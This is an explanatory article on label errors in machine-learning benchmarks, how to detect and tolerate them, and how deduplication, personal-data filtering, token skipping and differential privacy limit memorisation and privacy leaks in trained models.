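Automatic labelling also introduces errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined seven benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) and traced their errors to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous questions with no single defensible answer, and mistakes copied from older datasets. Language models increasingly write the labels. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to judge whether another model's answers to maths problems were correct. Human annotators agreed with its judgements on 91–95% of the answers, depending on the dataset.

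### How common they are

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

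| Dataset | Wrong labels | Share of checked flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 0.54% | 20% |
| 20news (online posts) | 1.09% | 88% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 1.35% | 90% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 1.54% | 19% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | 55% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 3.90% | 73% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5.83% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 5.85% | 26% |
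| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | 75% |

The average error rate was 3.3%. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged. Annotators have since rechecked all 50,000 of the ImageNet images in the table, most recently for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the labels are wrong by that count. An earlier check put the figure at 15.7%. The two checks agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images, so even careful human review leaves the error rate uncertain.

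Audits of more specialised benchmarks have found much higher rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items checked in those two benchmarks, which test whether a model can translate English sentences into formal logic. Leading models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged 26.6% of the answers in MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage, a very small sample.

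### How faulty tests and memorisation spoiled a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a fault in a program and has to write a fix. Hidden tests determine whether the fix is correct, so they serve as the label. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped to select the tasks, with three reviewing each one. The research group had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and the page now marks the benchmark as flawed.

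OpenAI released the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description, so a correct fix under any other name failed.

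The models had also memorised some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmer's fix exactly when given part of a task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. The comment is stronger evidence of memorisation, because a good programmer might guess a fix of two or three lines but is unlikely to guess the exact wording of a comment.

The two faults made each other worse. If a test demands a detail that is missing from the description, a model that has seen the original code has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the software's release notes. If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks without such knowledge, the highest possible score without memorisation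 would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, and memorisation may also explain some of the passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of all the tasks, estimates that 15–24% are unsolvable. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking should include audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset.

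### Confident learning, step by step

The 2021 audit of ten datasets used confident learning, an algorithm designed to work with any classifier that outputs probabilities (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2019).

The first step is to get a prediction for each example from a model that did not train on it. One can split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every part has predictions. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes that a model's predictions would be overconfident on examples it had trained on. A model that had memorised the label "dog" for a mislabelled cat would give that label a high probability, so its prediction would not reveal the error.

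The second step sets a threshold for each class. For class *j*, it is the average probability that the model gives to *j* among the examples labelled *j*:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}p_j(x)$$

Here *X_j* is the set of those examples and *p_j*(*x*) is the predicted probability. If a model generally predicts lower probabilities for dogs than for cats, the threshold for dogs is lower.

In the third step, an example counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it is counted only in the one with the highest probability. Here are six photos with invented probabilities.

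| Photo | Label | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat | 0.98 | 0.02 | Probably a cat |
| Blurred cat | cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | Not counted |
| Hairless cat | cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | Probably a dog |
| Clear dog | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Probably a dog |
| Small dog | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Probably a dog |
| Ordinary cat | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | Probably a cat |

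The threshold for "cat" is (0.98 + 0.55 + 0.27)/3 = 0.60, and for "dog" it is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.05)/3 = 0.55. The blurred cat reaches neither. The other five photos give this table of suspected errors:

| | Probably a cat | Probably a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled "dog" | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm then scales each row to match the number of photos with that label. The first row covers only two of the three photos labelled "cat", so its entries become 1.5 each. The estimated number of errors is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. To identify the likely errors, the 2021 audit ranked examples by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. The mislabelled cat comes first with −0.90, and the hairless cat, which is labelled correctly, comes second with −0.46.

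Real datasets have many more examples per class, so the estimates are less erratic, but similar false alarms still occur. In the 2021 audit, the algorithm wrongly flagged a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, labelled "aeroplane". In CIFAR-10, 221 of the 275 flagged labels were correct, so deleting every flagged photo would have removed about four good examples for each bad one.

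Confident learning also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is false for human labels. Errors that follow a pattern are especially hard to find, because a model can learn the pattern and predict the same wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in ImageNet, where larger models matched the wrong labels on mislabelled photos more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

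### Do more models help?

Checking labels against many models instead of one still produces false alarms. In an audit of cybersecurity questions, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a question if at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. Of the flagged questions that an automated check examined, 23.8% had a wrong official answer and 65.4% were false alarms. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* did much better with a statistical model of how 114 models answered each question. 81% of the items it flagged were wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest.

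Guo tested a rule on ImageNet that flagged an image only if all 66 classifiers disagreed with its label. The rule flagged 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total, and 61% of these had a wrong label. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, the rule caught only about 0.61 × 3.8/11.1 = 21% of the errors.

These results also show that few such failures involve images that are really hard to classify. Another 26% of the images had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% had a correct label and a single object that no classifier could name. Benchmark builders often keep the examples that models fail on, hoping to collect hard ones, but this can concentrate errors. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label.

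### Watching how a model learns an example

Other methods need only one training run. Networks usually fit wrong labels late, so an example whose loss stays high for many epochs may be mislabelled. Li and colleagues describe a score that counts the epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label. It has a correlation of 0.85 with a score that requires training many models.

Suppose training lasts 100 epochs. The model fits an ordinary cat photo from epoch 5 and the mislabelled one from epoch 60, giving scores of 96 and 41. If it also fits the hairless cat from epoch 60, that photo gets 41 too, because the score measures how hard an example is to learn, whatever the reason.

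How quickly a model forgets a label is also evidence of whether the label is wrong. One can continue training the finished model on other data, without the example, and see how soon it stops giving the recorded label. It should forget the mislabelled cat's label quickly, because every ordinary cat in the new data pulls its prediction back towards "cat". Little in the new data contradicts the hairless cat's label, so the model may keep it longer. The speed of forgetting could separate the two cases better than the loss does, although a hairless cat that looks very like a dog would still be hard to distinguish from a mislabelled one.

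### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A developer can also leave the errors in the data and try to stop the model from memorising them. The simplest method is early stopping, which ends training before the late phase when networks fit wrong labels. This also gives the model less time to learn atypical examples.

Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues proposed in their 2020 work on the two phases, lets training continue. For each example, it keeps a running average **t** of the model's past predictions and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with this average:

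$$\ell=-\log p(\text{label})+\lambda\log\left(1-\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{t}\right)$$

Here **p** is the current list of class probabilities, **p** · **t** is the sum of the products class by class, and λ sets the strength of the second term. For the mislabelled cat, the average after the early phase is 95% "cat" and 5% "dog". If the model switches from that prediction to 95% "dog", the first term falls from 3.00 to 0.05, but the logarithm in the second term rises from −2.35 to −0.10. With λ = 3, that rise adds 6.8 to the loss, more than the 2.9 drop in the first term, so training discourages the switch. The drawback is that the second term also makes early mistakes harder to correct, such as classifying the hairless cat as a dog.

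Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest loss in each batch. If 20% of labels are wrong, it might drop the fifth with the highest loss, which is likely to include the hairless cat. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention versions where two networks choose examples for each other, which should stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' own method, LIMIT, restricts how much information about the labels reaches the weights. The label enters each update through the gradient at the output, which is the predicted probability minus the label. LIMIT adds a second network that guesses the label from the photo alone, and it updates the classifier with that guess instead of the dataset's label. The second network is itself trained on the dataset's labels and could memorise their errors, so the researchers also penalise large updates to keep those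 errors from reaching the classifier.

The LIMIT experiments measured memorisation as well as accuracy. In the MNIST test described earlier, LIMIT's predictions matched only about 20% of the training labels, the level expected of a network that has memorised none of the wrong labels. The table shows test accuracy on clean labels, using the best version of LIMIT in each case.

| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Standard training | LIMIT |
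|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80%, random | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, random | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, random | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| Clothing1M | about 40%, real | 68.9% | 71.4% |

The gain was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos with real labelling errors. These errors depend on the photo, so the second network may learn to guess some of them. The research on benign overfitting also showed that a model can be accurate and still have stored errors. A developer who cares about privacy should measure how many of the wrong labels the finished model reproduces.

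### Errors and atypical examples look alike

All these methods look for examples that a model predicts poorly, which include rare but correct ones. Li and colleagues warn that privacy measures which suppress noise can also discard atypical examples and so reduce fairness. If a medical dataset contains only a few patients from some group, label filters may flag their records as errors even when the labels are correct. Feldman's long-tail theorem implies that losing such records reduces accuracy on similar patients. The earlier experiments that removed ImageNet's most memorised photos or penalised memorisation support this only indirectly, because they did not test label filters.

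Li and colleagues report one proposed way to separate errors from rare cases. Predictions for valid rare examples should be consistent across models and stay stable when the input changes slightly, while predictions for outliers should do neither. This can work only if the data contain a few similar examples, because a single hairless cat gives the models no pattern to agree on.

Human review is more reliable. For ImageNet-A, another collection of photos that models fail on, people selected clear images of single objects after the automatic step. Guo estimates its error rate at 10%, about the same as for ImageNet as a whole, so human selection can evidently undo the concentration of errors. But in the 2021 audit, some corrections were wrong even when all five workers agreed.

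How a developer handles a flagged example matters as much as flagging it. Automatically changing the hairless cat's label to "dog" would add an error to the dataset, and deleting the photo would remove the only example of its kind. Having a person check the photo takes a little time, but the 2021 audit required such checks on only 11% of ImageNet's images.

### The privacy onion effect

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10 to test whether removing the records most exposed to membership inference, which may be outliers, protects everyone who remains. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of the photos, and used the likelihood-ratio attack to measure how exposed each photo was. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed photos, a tenth of the dataset, and repeated the procedure on the other 45,000.

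| | Members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 photos | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed photos, before removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 photos, after removal and retraining | 0.6% |

Removing the most exposed photos should have made the attack 15 times less successful, but it made it only two or three times less successful. Once those photos were gone, others that had been fairly safe became exposed. The same effect appeared on CIFAR-100.

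They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Measurement error was too small to matter. Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photos.
- The smaller dataset was not responsible, because removing 5,000 random photos left the attack about as successful as before.
- Duplicates could not explain the effect, which persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 near-copies.
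- Removal did not simply free up space in the model for memorising other photos. When the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels, the remaining photos were no safer.

This probably happens because similar outliers make one another less distinctive. A cat in an odd pose stands out less if the data contain a few even odder cats, because models trained without it have still seen something like it. To test this, the researchers chose ten photos for which removing all 5,000 outliers had sharply raised the attack's accuracy, from 71% to 90%. Removing just 25 carefully chosen photos for each target produced more than half of that increase. For ten random targets, removing 25 photos each raised the accuracy only from 67% to 71%.

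A privacy test is valid only for the dataset it was run on. If some people withdraw their records, other people's records that had seemed safe may need to be tested again.

### Does correcting a label protect anyone?

The onion experiment removed outliers of every kind, and few of them can have been mislabelled. Between 0.5% and 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, depending on the audit. If the training labels have a similar error rate, about 270 to 400 of them are wrong. Even if all of those were among the 5,000 photos removed, they would make up at most 8% of them. The result is therefore a reason for caution about deleting unusual records, but only weak evidence about correcting labels.

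Correcting a label, unlike deleting the photo, keeps the photo in the dataset. Once the mislabelled cat photo has the right label, it is an ordinary example, so the likelihood-ratio attack should reveal almost nothing about it. This protection depends on the photo being typical. A photo of a hairless cat labelled "truck" would still be an outlier if its label were corrected to "cat".

Correcting a label should also help protect similar records. The poisoning experiments showed that mislabelled copies make a correctly labelled photo much easier to identify. Once a wrong label is corrected, it agrees with the labels of similar photos. Correction is therefore better than deletion, which removes any protection the photo gave to others.

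Correcting labels probably gives modest protection on average. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the likelihood-ratio attack was only about 5 points less accurate with clean labels than with 10% of them wrong. That comparison is weak evidence about the most exposed records, so a developer who corrects labels should retrain the model, which still contains the old labels, and then repeat the attack on the corrected records and their neighbours.

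Correcting a label could increase the harm in some cases. If a clinic has wrongly recorded an unusual patient as healthy, a model that memorises the label stores a false statement. Once the clinic corrects the record and retrains the model, an attacker who recovers the label learns the patient's real diagnosis.

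## Do deduplication and the removal of personal data stop memorisation?

Deduplication and the removal of personal data both reduce memorisation, but neither stops it. Language models mostly reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data, so deleting the extra copies greatly reduces memorisation. But the usual deduplication filters leave many slightly altered copies, which also add to memorisation. Detectors of personal data miss some of it, and deleting one person's details can lead a model to reveal someone else's.

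### How filters find repeated text

The simplest filter deletes exact copies of documents, but it misses a paragraph that appears on thousands of otherwise different web pages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) therefore searched for any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so they joined the whole dataset into one sequence and sorted all its endings alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that start with the same text land next to each other, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours. It then deletes the repeated run from one of the two documents.

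A few changed words can defeat this filter, so the researchers also tested MinHash, a technique from 1997 for finding documents that are nearly the same. It treats each document as a set of five-token sequences. The Jaccard index of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. To estimate it cheaply, a program uses a hash function to turn each sequence into a random-looking number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. With 9,000 such numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, the program examines a pair more closely if all 20 numbers match in at least one group. For a pair with Jaccard index *s*, the chance of this is

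$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

which is 30% for *s* = 0.7 and 99.5% for *s* = 0.8. The last step is to compute the edit similarity, which is 1 minus the share of tokens that one would have to change to turn one document into the other. Lee and colleagues treated a pair as duplicates if this was above 0.8.

Suppose a web crawl contains two appointment letters from a clinic, each 200 tokens long. They differ only at tokens 40, 80, 120 and 160, where one has "Anna", "Monday", "Basel" and "knee" and the other has "Maria", "Friday", "Geneva" and "hip". Each letter has 196 overlapping five-token sequences, and each differing token appears in five of them.

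| Test | Result for the two letters | Needed for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Longest identical run | 40 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Jaccard index | 176/216 = 0.81 | About 0.7 or more |
| Edit similarity | 0.98 | Above 0.8 |

The exact filter keeps both letters, and the near-duplicate filter deletes one. But if the same text appeared inside two long, otherwise different documents, both filters would miss it, because the documents as a whole would have little in common.

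### The experiments that made deduplication standard

Lee and colleagues applied both filters to C4, a collection of 360 million English web documents. One 61-word passage of wedding advice appeared 61,036 times. Many near-duplicates were computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their places and dates. The largest group of near-duplicates had 250,933 documents.

The researchers then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on each version of the data and had it write 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows how much of the output was copied from the training data in runs of at least 50 tokens.

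| Training data | Copied output after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by about 90% without making the models worse at predicting new text. The original C4 had already been filtered to remove placeholder text, code and prohibited words, and had undergone a simpler deduplication of whole paragraphs. Such content filtering evidently doesn't prevent copying by itself, although the experiment did not measure how much it helped.

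Some memorisation remained after deduplication. Given the start of a training document, the deduplicated models were still more likely to reproduce the rest if the original dataset had contained duplicates of it. Carlini and colleagues later tested the same models and suggested that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Regeneration thus rose roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so halving the copies would reduce it to about an eighth. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled regeneration, whatever the number of copies.

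Kandpal and colleagues examined a million samples from each of two models, one trained on C4 and the other on a deduplicated version of it. The original model's samples contained 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, while the deduplicated model's contained 68,090. They also tested three membership attacks meant to tell copied passages from newly written ones. Deduplication weakened two of them considerably. The third compares the model with another language model, and its chance of ranking a copied passage above a new one fell only from 88% to 87%. The deduplicated model copied far less, but an attacker could still recognise much of what it did copy.

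Developers adopted deduplication quickly. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), nearly every larger language model known at the time either used it or came with too little information to tell. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, developers removed about 17% of documents as exact duplicates and then searched for near-duplicates across 99 web crawls. They valued this mainly because it let them control how often to repeat chosen texts. A model trained on "deduplicated" data may therefore have trained on some texts many times, and this repetition would probably bring back some of the memorisation.

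### Altered copies add up

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether near-copies strengthen a model's memory of a passage. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and planted each one ten times in its own book. In some versions all ten copies were identical, and in others nine of the ten had some tokens replaced. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one epoch, then used a membership attack to distinguish the planted originals from 100 similar passages they had left out.

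The last column of the table, calculated from the attack's results, shows how much of the benefit of nine extra exact copies remains when the copies are altered.

| Planted text | Chance of ranking a planted passage above an unplanted one | Share of the effect of exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 59% | 0% |
| Original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 68% | 29% |
| Original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 87% | 90% |
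| Ten exact copies | 90% | 100% |

Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to avoid a filter that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens. The filter would leave all ten copies in place, and the model would memorise the passage almost as well as if the copies were identical.

The team published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. Imperial's account of it, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), reports that near-copies with 10% of their content changed kept 60–80% of the effect of exact copies. In real training data, passages with 1,000 exact copies had more than 20,000 near-copies, so a filter that removed all but one of the exact copies could leave most of the repetition in place.

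The 2024 experiment is weaker evidence about private information, because the planted passages were artificial and the researchers measured whether an attacker could detect them, not whether the model would output them. Near-copies also mainly reinforce what they share. The clinic's letters share their standard wording, while "Anna" and "knee" appear in only one letter. A private detail is more exposed if it stays the same while the text around it changes, such as a home address that appears in many slightly different online profiles. Ntumba gives the example of colleagues who ask a chatbot for help with an email, slides and talking points about the same confidential project. If the developer trains on those conversations, the model could memorise their shared content even though no two requests are alike.

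A stricter filter could remove more near-copies, but it would also delete useful text. Lee and colleagues point out that deleting repeated passages can remove an author's credit but leave the author's words. Some tasks, such as answering factual questions from memory, also depend on memorisation. No similarity threshold is likely to suit every model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, for more capable models, texts with the same meaning have much the same effect on training even if their wording differs. That paper is about wasted training data rather than copied text, so its relevance to privacy is uncertain.

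### What detectors of personal data miss

Deduplication keeps one copy of everything, so a credit card number that appears only once stays in the data. Developers therefore also search for personal data and delete it or replace it with a placeholder such as "[NAME]". Pattern rules find details with a fixed format, such as the nine digits of an American Social Security number. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to find details with no fixed format, by marking names, places and dates.

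In the invented sentence "Anna Berg, who runs the only bakery in Sandvik, has epilepsy", a detector can remove the name and perhaps the town. Anyone who lives in Sandvik can still identify her if the town is left in, and even if both are removed, a reader who knows the bakery from other details in the document might recognise her.

Detectors often miss personal data even in standard formats. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a test of four widely used tools on 1,773 documents that people had checked by hand. Presidio found a Social Security number in 97% of the documents that contained one, Google's tool in 93%, Amazon's in 77% and Microsoft's in 70%. Seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information that the researchers recorded could not be detected by any of the tools, and tools that found addresses did not distinguish homes from offices. The researchers ended up marking the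 documents by hand, which would be impossible for a training set of trillions of tokens.

Newer detectors do better on some types of personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared detectors on chatbot conversations. Four detectors each found over 99% of email addresses at a false-positive rate of 0.25%. The three detectors with results for credit card numbers found between 71% and 99% of them. These figures depend on which labels count as correct. The study's own detector found 95% of driving licence numbers under its unified labelling rules, but only 60% under the dataset's original labels. Label noise therefore affects the tools that remove personal data as well as the models trained on the remaining data.

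Even a detector with 95% recall misses 50,000 names in a dataset that contains a million. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation called 95% recall acceptable for highly sensitive health information. It calculates that search records shared under an EU competition law would need 97.6% under one set of assumptions about the risk, and describes this as hard to achieve on large and varied data. None of the four tools in the document test reached 97.6% even for Social Security numbers, though the required level would differ for other data.

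Removing all personal data isn't always practical, because some tasks need it. A developer who wants a model to summarise patients' histories can't delete every age and date. But leaving such details in is risky. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations that contained invented personal details, and recovered some of those details from the models. Knowing even a little about a person's circumstances, such as their symptoms, could make the attack substantially more successful.

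### Deleting one person's details can expose another's

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how people adding or withdrawing their data affects everyone else. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on this text. They prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted the training addresses in its output.

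First they trained ten models on growing sets of addresses. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Part of this increase is expected because there were more addresses to reveal, but the addresses from the smallest set also became easier to extract. The model trained on the full set revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of them as the model trained on the smallest set.

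This probably happens because addresses share pieces, such as first names and the names of email providers. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. When Borkar and colleagues removed text with overlapping names from the later training data and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of the 177 were still extractable.

Deleting some addresses also exposed others. The researchers removed every address that a model had revealed and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. The new model revealed addresses that the first had not, much like the onion effect in image classifiers. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the same prompts no longer produced any addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. Retraining without any deletions exposed fewer, so random differences between training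 runs can't explain the whole effect. The newly revealed addresses had fairly high probabilities in the first model, which suggests that they were already close to extractable.

The training text contained unusually many email addresses, and Borkar and colleagues did not test other kinds of personal data. The effect might be weaker for random numbers, which don't share first names the way email addresses can.

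### Training that skips some tokens

Developers can also change the training procedure so that a model cannot easily learn a passage whole. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the loss:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here *Gᵢ* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context, but it isn't trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

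The effect grows with the length of the passage. If a model gives every next token of a memorised passage a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of the tokens and the model gives each of those a probability of 95%, the figure falls to 1%.

If the procedure chose the skipped tokens at random each time, the model would eventually learn all of a repeated passage. Hans and colleagues therefore applied a hash function to the 13 tokens before each position and used the result to decide whether to skip the token at that position. Identical copies then always have the same tokens skipped.

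In a deliberately extreme test, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. It memorised 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none when a quarter of the tokens were skipped. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later found that skipping only 2% of tokens kept the overlap between a model's output and the original text (1 is a perfect copy) below 0.4 after 128 exposures, compared with more than 0.95 for ordinary training. Skipping tokens did not lower scores on standard ability tests. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a family of open models, used the technique in training.

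Skipping tokens during training is less effective against text that a model has already memorised. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the technique reduced exact copying to about the level of unseen text in models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Copying by the larger model still rose slightly during training, probably because it had already learned the skipped tokens from Wikipedia.

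Altered copies are a problem here too, as Hans and colleagues acknowledge. Changing one word in a passage changes the hash for the next 13 positions, so training on the altered copy may teach the model tokens that were skipped in the original. Because training skips a quarter of the tokens, it also needs about a third more text to match ordinary training, or 26.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

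Skipping tokens during training protects short secrets much less than books. If a card number takes up six tokens and training skips each with a probability of 25%, there is an 18% chance that it skips none of them. At a skipping rate of 2%, the chance is 89%. Even if training skips one three-digit token, an attacker who extracts the rest has at most 1,000 possibilities to try. Skipping tokens also doesn't hide which passages a model was trained on. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one attack still identified more than 60% of the repeated Wikipedia passages in the training data.

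### Who bears the remaining risk?

| Practice | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing exact duplicates | Copying of heavily repeated passages | Altered copies and the last exact copy | People and authors whose text circulates in many versions |
| Removing near-duplicate documents | Copying of template pages and republished articles | Similar passages inside different documents | People whose details recur in varied contexts |
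| Removing personal data | Leaks of details in common formats | Missed details and revealing context | People whose details the tools do not recognise |
| Deleting records on request | Leaks of the deleted records after retraining | Similar records | People who did not ask for deletion |
| Skipping tokens | Long word-for-word copies | Short secrets and evidence of membership | People with a short secret in the data |

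Developers choose the filters and thresholds and save money by training on less text, but the people in the data bear most of the harm when a filter fails. These people usually can't check whether a detector missed their details, or whether deleting someone else's details made their own easier to extract. A developer can check some of this by retraining the model and repeating the extraction tests on all the remaining records. Each round requires another training run, which is practical for a small fine-tuned model but rarely for a large one trained from scratch.

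## What do private training, memorisation tests and unlearning add?

Private training sets a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record. None of the remedies described so far offers such a limit for whole records. However, private training greatly reduces accuracy and gives little protection to information that many records repeat. Memorisation tests can find leaks but can't prove that there are none. Most unlearning methods seem to hide information without removing it from the model.

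### What differential privacy guarantees

Take a clinic's records with and without one patient, Anna. Differential privacy requires that training on either dataset lead to any given result with nearly the same probability, so the finished model can reveal little about whether Anna was included. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2006. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and every set *S* of possible results,

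$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The probabilities come from the random noise that the algorithm adds. With ε = 0.1, including Anna can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely, and with ε = 2, at most 7.4 times as likely. δ is a small extra allowance, which developers set close to zero.

The definition also limits membership inference. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to flag Anna as a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

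$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

This holds for every possible attack. The table treats δ as zero, and its last column assumes that 10% of the candidates are members.

| ε | Most members an attack can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest possible share of correct accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.7% |

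At ε = 8, the formula allows a true-positive rate of 298%, so it says nothing at this false-positive rate.

### One step of DP-SGD

One step of DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about *B* examples.
2. Compute the gradient *gᵢ* of each example separately.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit *C* to length *C*. This is called clipping.
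4. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise in proportion to *C*, divide by *B* and update the weights.

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_i g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right]$$

The developer then calculates ε from the noise level σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

Clipping reduces the influence of wrong labels when that influence would otherwise be greatest. In the earlier example, the five cat photos labelled "dog" eventually had a combined pull of 4.95, against 0.95 for the 95 clean ones. If clipping limits each photo's pull to 0.1, the five mislabelled photos together contribute at most 0.5, so the net pull stays towards "cat".

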